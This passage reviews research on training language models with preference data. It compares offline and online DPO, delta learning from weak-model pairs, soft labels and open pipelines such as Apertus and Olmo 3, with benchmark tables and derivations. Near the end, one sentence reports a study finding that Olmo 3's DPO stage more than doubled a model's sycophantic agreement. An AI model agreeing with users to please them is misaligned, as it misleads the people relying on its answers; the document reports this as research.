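The largest recent test is from a Swiss public project that publishes its models together with their data and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The figures are averages over many benchmarks, in percent. They are comparable only within a column, because the 8B and 70B columns use different tests and starting stages.

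| Training | 8B, development tests | 8B, held-out tests | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed | 55.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 | – |

At 8B parameters, online DPO was only slightly ahead of offline DPO, and both combinations of the two beat either method alone. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their final 8B checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, so they used online DPO alone for the released model.

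These runs changed much more than the sampling time. A pool of 24 other models wrote the offline responses, and a different, much larger judge labelled them. Only the offline loss divided by response length. The gap at 8B may therefore be small because good teacher data made up for the offline sampling.

In an earlier set of 8B runs, a programming error kept the supposedly online generator from receiving new weights, so the starting policy wrote all the responses. The best of these runs still improved the average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on the other models' responses. That 0.7-point lead is about the same as online DPO's 0.6-point lead on the development tests. The checkpoints and tests differed, and the faulty runs benefited from a search over three learning rates. Even so, part of the apparent advantage of online sampling here may come from using the policy's own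 responses, whether or not they are refreshed.

At 70B, offline DPO had the higher average score, mostly because it scored 39.5% on chat, compared with 24.2% for online DPO. Its responses averaged 501 tokens, compared with 231 for online DPO. Online DPO scored higher in knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

The online run was at a disadvantage because it used the learning rate and penalty that had worked best at 8B. Xu and colleagues had found in a test on the previous generation's 70B model that these settings shortened responses sharply and cut the coding score from 60.5% to 44.3%, while gentler settings avoided the damage. The 70B result therefore doesn't establish that offline data is better for large models. For the released 70B model, Xu and colleagues first ran offline DPO to restore longer responses, then online DPO at half the earlier learning rate.

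## When offline data does as well or better

In the Apertus runs at 8 billion parameters, online DPO's small lead may have come partly from which model wrote the responses, not just from when they were sampled. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the model that wrote the responses in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* and found that some models learn more from other models' responses than from their own.

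They trained three models with DPO for two rounds on the UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the policy, which wrote two responses to every prompt at the start of the round. PairRM, the small judge model that Yu and colleagues also used, relabelled all the pairs so that both sources were judged by the same standard. Each round was one pass over about 61,000 pairs, or roughly 480 updates.

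Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the most prior training, since Meta had already aligned it with human feedback. Zephyr was the SFT version, before its DPO stage. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had only been pretrained until Sun and colleagues gave it a similar SFT step. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
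|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Fixed dataset | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own responses | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the fixed dataset, and a second round on the fixed dataset added almost nothing. Zephyr at first gained more from the fixed dataset (12.7 points) than from its own responses (5.6 points). After a round on the fixed dataset, it gained much more from its own responses than from the fixed dataset. Zephyr reached 33.28% when it trained on the fixed dataset first and its own responses second, compared with 22.22% in the reverse order.

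The Phi-2 results are weaker evidence for offline data. Training on its own responses made the model slightly worse in the first round, but the fixed dataset barely helped, and its best result was only 0.6 points above the starting model on a test of 805 prompts.

The first round compares two offline datasets, one from other models and one self-generated. Sun and colleagues did not test whether Zephyr would have done even better with new samples every few updates.

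### Diverse data first, better data later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. A weak policy rarely writes a good response, so comparing two of its own responses teaches it little about the judge's preferences. In this "preference injection" stage, it benefits most from diverse pairs. Once it can write good responses, it enters a "preference fine-tuning" stage, in which the quality of the responses matters more. On this account, Llama-3 was in the later stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the earlier one, and Zephyr moved to the later one after a round of training on the fixed dataset.

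To separate the effect of these properties from the effect of who wrote the data, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third set of pairs and trained Zephyr on those. The Llama pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair came from the same model, as in on-policy data. After correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the Llama responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones in 58.8% of comparisons.

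In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses and far less than the fixed dataset. After a round on the fixed dataset, the Llama pairs raised the win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more fixed data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Good responses from a stronger model were therefore not enough in the first round, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train an SFT model on pairs from a finished online policy.

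Sun and colleagues measure diversity narrowly, as the gap between the log-probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. Two responses with nothing in common would count as similar if the model assigned them equal probability. The UltraFeedback pairs also differ from the Llama pairs in that they usually compare responses from two different models. The benefit may come from this contrast rather than from diversity in the usual sense.

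To find the boundary between the stages, Sun and colleagues have the judge compare each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the fixed dataset for every prompt. If the fixed responses win most of these comparisons, the developer should train on the fixed dataset, and otherwise on the policy's own responses. They used 2,000 prompts, which gives 8,000 comparisons, and estimate that the test takes 3.2% of the resources needed for one training pass.

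The justification starts from an imaginary distribution $\pi_G$ that matches the judge's preferences exactly:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

The better source of data is supposed to be the one closer to $\pi_G$. Nobody can compute that distance, so Sun and colleagues compare how often each source ranks two responses in the same order as the judge. They assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, which was true of the policies in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Under that assumption, a source agrees with the judge exactly when its own response wins, so they can measure agreement by counting wins.

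The policy's share of wins was 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and in each case the rule picked the source that worked better in the first round. (The paper's formula gives the fixed dataset's share instead, but the reported values fit the rule only if they are the policy's share.) Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round on the fixed dataset, and the rule correctly called for the switch. The rule also picked the better source in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although the Pythia differences were all below one point.

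The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The policy won 58% of comparisons, which favored using its own responses again, but training on them gave a win rate of 19.16%, compared with 22.22% for the fixed dataset. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons when the check was repeated with the method used for the Llama pairs. PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the benchmark's judge, evidently disagreed about which responses were better. A developer with a poor judge would get unreliable results from the test. The test also favored Llama-3's own responses in a run with a different loss, SLiC-HF, but training on them after the fixed dataset cut the win rate to 12.66%, about half that of the starting model.

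A deeper problem is that the test measures quality, while a weak policy, according to the account, needs diversity. PairRM ranked Llama-3's responses above the fixed ones, and the fixed ones above Zephyr's. The test would therefore almost certainly have favored the Llama pairs over Zephyr's own responses for training Zephyr, but the two worked equally well. The test is a useful rough check on a particular dataset, but it doesn't measure what stage the policy is in.

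### Better labels for the same responses

A fixed dataset can also yield more if its labels carry more information. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* introduces DP3O, which fits a reward model to the fixed pairs and then uses it to soften their labels. For each pair, the reward model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is better. The policy then trains offline on the same pairs with the loss that Bai and colleagues used for labels given as probabilities, applied to the DPO margin instead of a reward gap. The target probability is

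$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target is 0.8. With $\alpha=0$ and $\hat p=0.2$, the reward model overrules the label, and training starts by making the response marked as better less likely.

Soft labels help because a single label is a noisy sample. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, DPO trains on a win for one side or the other, while DP3O trains on an estimate of the 60%. The reward model also seems less prone to fitting noise. When the researchers assigned the training labels at random, a 1.4-billion-parameter DPO policy memorised them almost perfectly, while a reward model built on the same network stayed at chance. However, any errors in the reward model pass into the soft labels.

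The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. The policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and a reward model trained on the same fixed pairs chose the best and worst.

| Method | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses | Average | Gain in gold reward |
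|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 1.22 |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.39 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.04% | 29.45% | 41.24% | 0.16 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.01% | 45.66% | 61.84% | 1.20 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 1.71 |

The paper describes DP3O as comparable to the final round of iterative DPO, with less training time. That is fair for the win rate against the SFT model, where the two differ by less than 2 points. But against the dataset's chosen responses, which are harder to beat, DP3O is almost 8 points behind, and the sampling error with 2,500 test prompts is only about one point. DP3O closes half the gap between offline and iterative DPO in average win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. Iterative DPO was also still improving quickly when the experiment ended. The paper's later statement that DP3O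 narrows the gap is more accurate, at least when the labels are reasonably clean. Under heavy label noise, DP3O does better than iterative DPO.

Another set of runs helps separate the causes of the gap. Iterative DPO averaged a 66.76% win rate when it ranked new responses with the policy's implied reward instead of a separate reward model. New responses alone therefore added about 3.5 points over offline DPO, and the separate reward model added nearly 6 more. DP3O, which used the reward model but no new responses, gained 4.7 points. Adding soft labels to iterative DPO raised its win rate to 74.25%, so the two improvements can work together. These results support the argument of Swamy and colleagues that reward models are easier to learn than policies, but they also show that new responses help.

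DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on larger models trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

### Research agents trained without online reinforcement learning

Offline training is especially attractive for research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. Every response sampled during online training sets off a series of live searches, and outside services can fail or limit requests. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by training an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline.

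The agent started as Qwen3-8B and was trained with SFT on 33,000 recorded searches by proprietary models, filtered to keep only those that reached a correct answer and passed other quality checks. This model then made several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total for DPO. The agent therefore learned from its own attempts, but all of them were generated before DPO began.

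The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, test the ability to find obscure facts. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard academic questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
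| OffSeeker-8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor-32B, online RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – | 53.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer, the strongest agent of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning, each won three of six tests. OffSeeker and WebSailor-32B each won two of four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent does not need online reinforcement learning, and that OffSeeker can rival 30-billion-parameter agents trained online. The second claim depends on which agent OffSeeker is compared with. WebSailor-v2, which is about the same size as WebSailor-32B, beat OffSeeker by 17 to 23 points on all four tests they share.

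These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of online training, because the agents learned from different example searches and tasks. Most of the rivals' scores also come from published reports, although Zhou and colleagues tested WebExplorer themselves. OffSeeker already had most of its ability after SFT, when it matched WebExplorer on GAIA. DPO then added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

The rows that show a single agent before and after reinforcement learning are more informative. WebSailor-v2 gained between 6.7 and 15.8 points, far more than OffSeeker gained from DPO, but DeepDive-9B gained at most 3.0 points and lost 0.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. A fair test would train the same SFT model with DPO and with online reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 GRPO updates on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model to measure costs, which included about $350 in search fees, but did not compare the result with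 DPO.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

The dataset's chosen responses need to be better than what the policy would write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only SFT. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. With the worst response always rejected, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied and the best response was always chosen.

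Sampling new rejected responses from the policy during training also made little difference. With the best responses kept fixed as the chosen ones, the win rate was 37.6%, about one point above the fully offline result. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%.

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can learn. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

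$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the policy matches $\pi_w$. But developers usually set $\beta$ much lower. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. The policy can then produce better responses than the average chosen one by exaggerating the differences between chosen and rejected responses, which is the idea behind delta learning.

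The dataset also has to contain examples of the behaviour the developer wants, because the DPO loss does not directly reward a skill that is missing from the data. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the dataset never includes it. This cannot hold exactly for a real network, whose weights affect many responses at once, and Song and colleagues give a case in which DPO correctly promotes an unseen response.

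Fixed data is a safer choice for open-ended tasks than for mathematics or code. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared UltraFeedback's responses with the starting policy's own, using one large reward model to label both. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sources nearly tied overall, with length-controlled win rates of 27.87% for the fixed responses and 27.28% for the policy's own. The policy's own responses did better on AlpacaEval's mathematics and coding prompts, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while the fixed responses did better on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. Each category is a small part of the test, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

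Adding some of the policy's own responses may be an easy way to improve even a good fixed dataset. With the total number of pairs unchanged, an equal mix of fixed and on-policy data reached 29.41%. For a model that had received only SFT, the mix reached 20.64%, compared with 14.23% for fixed data alone and 15.17% for on-policy data alone. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. The policy can generate all these responses before training starts, so the run remains offline.

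A dataset that is good enough for the first round of training may not be good enough for the next. Zephyr's responses lost 60% of comparisons with responses in the fixed dataset at the start, and won 66% after one round of training on it. A developer can easily check when the data is no longer good enough by repeating this comparison after each round with a judge they have reason to trust.

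## What open model pipelines show

Some developers publish a model's full training pipeline, which usually has several stages and so shows how offline and online training work together, although it is often unclear which part produced the gains. Olmo 3, one of the most fully documented, makes its offline data in a way that seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen responses need to be good. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved a policy with pairs in which both responses came from models no better than the policy.

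### Learning from two weak responses

According to the delta learning hypothesis, a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if imitating the better one would make the policy worse. To first test this, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen responses cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

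A second test measured the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the policy turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings, and the pairs did not indicate a limit. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

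Geng and colleagues ran a practical test by replacing the preference data of Tülu 3, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Tülu 3 is trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but used no judge. Instead, one small model wrote every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The evaluation scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

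| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs beat the original data by 0.4 points, too small a lead to show that they are better, but they clearly did as well. The comparison is with Tülu 3 after DPO and before RLVR. The recipe also worked on Olmo 2 7B, where it raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

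The small models were weaker than the policy on average, but not on every benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, about twice the policy's 31.2%, so it was a stronger teacher there. IFEval, which tests whether responses obey precise instructions, gives cleaner evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen scored 64.0%, below the policy's initial 71.3%, and the policy still rose to 78.6%. On DROP, a reading test where Qwen was far behind, the policy gained less than a point.

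Always preferring the larger model's response produces some wrong labels, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels overall. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labelling by model size.

### Why a difference can teach

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if $\theta^*\cdot x\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal model. Any other model is a vector $\theta$ that assigns label 1 a probability of $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. When the cosine of this angle is 0.8, the accuracy is 79.5%. It falls to 66.7% at a cosine of 0.5 and 59.7% at 0.3.

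Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and its two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. Each teacher labels every input. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label, $y_c$, and lowers that of the worse teacher's label, $y_r$. The gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$, so the update follows

$$\big(y_c-\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\big)x-\big(y_r-\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\big)x=(y_c-y_r)\,x.$$

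The student's own prediction cancels, and inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along $\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r$, the difference between the teachers' vectors after scaling each to length 1. The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is $0.5-0.3=0.2$. Because this is positive, the update moves the student towards the ideal model, although both teachers are worse than the student.

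The difference also contains the teachers' errors. If the errors of all three models point in unrelated directions, adding 0.05 times the difference to a student of length 1 raises its cosine from 0.8 to 0.802, but adding 0.5 times the difference lowers it to 0.715. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only for a limited amount of training. It also requires that the teachers' errors do not reinforce the student's too strongly, which is usually true when the vectors have many dimensions.

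Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers' errors point in the same direction, adding twice the difference raises the student's cosine to 0.887 and its accuracy to 84.7%. This may be one advantage of taking both responses from the same model family, though a language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier.

### How large the difference needs to be

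Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses affects training. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. The policy's performance rose with the gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the policy, making them better added little.

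This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues found that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. Improving the chosen responses also widened the gap between the two, and when the best responses were chosen, that gap may already have been large enough.

Pairs of excellent responses can be worse training data for a weak policy than pairs of mediocre ones. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the policy worse than it had been after SFT. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, which Geng and colleagues suspect is particularly harmful when both are much better than the policy's own. Tang and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained an SFT model on pairs from a finished online policy.

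Delta learning has also worked for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on mathematics problems. Pairing unchecked solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model worked about as well as pairing correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the 7B model with stronger ones barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved results on science and code, which the training problems did not cover.

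Whether the answers were correct made little difference in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which paired solutions from the same 4B model in every combination of correct and incorrect. The policy started at about 71.1% in mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0%, improving even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the policy learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO training itself, whatever the labels, although reversed pairs did harm in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

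Model size is a less reliable guide to response quality on reasoning tasks than on search tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared labels based on size with the known answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one correct and one incorrect response. Among those, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training on one pairing, which preferred a 7B search model's responses to those of its 3B version, did not improve a stronger student.

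### Olmo 3: offline pairs, then reinforcement learning

Ai2 used delta learning for Olmo 3, a family of 7 and 32 billion parameter models with public weights, data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

For the Think models, SFT uses about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning generated by other open models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The DPO dataset has 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues could not easily have used a judge and a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did, because few models have publicly available reasoning.

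The last stage uses a version of GRPO without the KL penalty, on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the mathematics, the code and whether responses follow precise instructions, while a language model judges the chat responses, so not all the rewards are verifiable. The generators receive new weights even in the middle of a response, so several versions of the policy can contribute to a single response.

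Further SFT of a 7B development model on the chosen responses lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, with declines on all ten, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the average to 72.9. The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model that scores 83.2 on these tests. The experiment shows that the contrast with a bad response was essential, but it does not test whether pairing two weak responses would have been enough. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that further SFT failed because the model had already learned from better examples during earlier SFT.

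They then trained the 7B Think model with and without each of the later stages, running RLVR for 1,000 updates. The average again covers ten benchmarks, and the table shows four of them: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), IFEval and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
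| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

The full sequence had the best average, 1.4 points above DPO alone and 2.2 above RLVR alone. The scores come from single evaluations, and GPQA scores typically vary by about 1.5 points between repeated evaluations, so the averages are more reliable than the individual columns.

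DPO's 0.8-point lead over RLVR is not evidence that offline sampling is better. The DPO pairs contained responses from a stronger model, whereas RLVR used only the policy's own responses and their scores. A longer RLVR run might also have put RLVR ahead.

DPO seems to give reinforcement learning more correct solutions to learn from. Given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the policy solved more of them after DPO than after SFT. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that the policy sometimes finds. The policy that had skipped DPO roughly caught up on the tests that RLVR targeted, but it stayed behind on others, such as AlpacaEval.

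The 32B Think model shows what each stage contributed. IFBench is a harder test of precise instructions, and PopQA tests factual recall.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 updates | RLVR, 2,300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
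| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in coding and RLVR all of it in following precise instructions, but RLVR also erased DPO's gains in chat and factual recall. The longer run, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, had not levelled off when Ai2 stopped it for lack of compute.

For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to modernise their older method, in which GPT-4 models judge responses from many other models. Newer generators and a newer judge gave an average of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old Olmo 2 data. They concluded that the responses had become too uniformly good to provide a contrast. They then included responses from weak models in every set and always rejected the worst response, which raised the average to 57.4. Delta learning alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

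About 70% of that last gain in the average comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the model trained on the combined data scored 66.9, compared with 49.5 for delta learning alone. Instruction following and chat improved by about four points each, and the other six benchmarks barely changed.

Performance on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores kept rising beyond that range. Large models tend to write longer responses than small ones, so training on delta pairs makes a policy wordy. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens. The resulting policy scored lower after DPO but higher after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it made better use of the limited response length during that stage.

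Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from within the team, defends keeping DPO on practical grounds, calling it "highly iterable, cheap, and stable". The DPO stage has side effects that these benchmarks do not measure. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement.

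### When the policy learns the wrong difference

The policy that turned every word into a heading had learned exactly the preference in its training pairs. In real pairs from a large and a small model, the responses differ in many such habits as well as in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that these other differences make data from a single pair of models unreliable.

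Curci and colleagues started with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model after SFT and its original preference data, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. DPO on this data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75 to 43.55. They then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. They tried five such pairs, including Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, the combination used for Olmo 3. The average change was −0.14 points, and the best pair gained only 0.67.

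The pattern seen with the 1B model also held for six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data raised their scores by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B did worse on all six and left three of them below their starting scores.

Curci and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses that have some superficial feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. If the two models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

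$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model writes every chosen response and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while the smaller model writes every rejected response and uses bullet points in 30%. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. A model trained with DPO can therefore lower its loss by learning to use bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the difference in formatting remains. When the pairs come from many models, the one that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the label less accurately. They remain useful for predicting it only if better models generally use more of them.

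The data fits this account. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The Olmo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but a simple classifier could still use formatting to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Policies trained on single-pair data also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses far more accurately than those trained on the original data, yet improved less on the benchmarks.

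Curci and colleagues did not remove the superficial differences and train again, so these findings do not prove that formatting caused the poor results. They instead drew responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, without a judge. This improved on the average single pair for three of the four policies they tested, but closed only 16% to 39% of the gap to the original data. The lack of a judge may explain much of the remaining gap, since a judge can rank a generally weaker model's response higher when it is better.

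Geng and colleagues had found no such gap when they trained Olmo 2 7B. Their policies were mostly larger than Curci and colleagues' policies, and their best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, was not among the five that Curci and colleagues tried. It is therefore unclear whether policy size or the choice of models explains the disagreement. Both results are compatible with Olmo 3 Instruct, where delta pairs worked well and adding judged pairs from many models improved performance further. A developer who cannot afford a judge should at least try several pairs of models and check that the policy has not simply learned to write longer or more heavily formatted responses.

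### How other pipelines divide the work

Other recent pipelines differ in whether and where they use offline preference data. They also differ in size, starting model, data and tests, so their final scores cannot show which arrangement is best.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that competes with 4-billion-parameter ones. Hugging Face reports training the model on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then applying SFT and anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. Weights & Biases describes the preference stage as off-policy and adds that the developers merged the final weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to preserve the model's ability to handle long texts. Ettinger and colleagues note that the model had no reinforcement learning stage. SmolLM3 therefore shows that a small model can be competitive without online training, but not how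 much online training would have added.

The Apertus project changed its alignment method within about a year. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the first version was trained with quantile reward policy optimization, which learns from a score for each response instead of a comparison between two. The developers chose it partly because it can train offline and needs much less computation than online reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning first and then relied mainly on online DPO.

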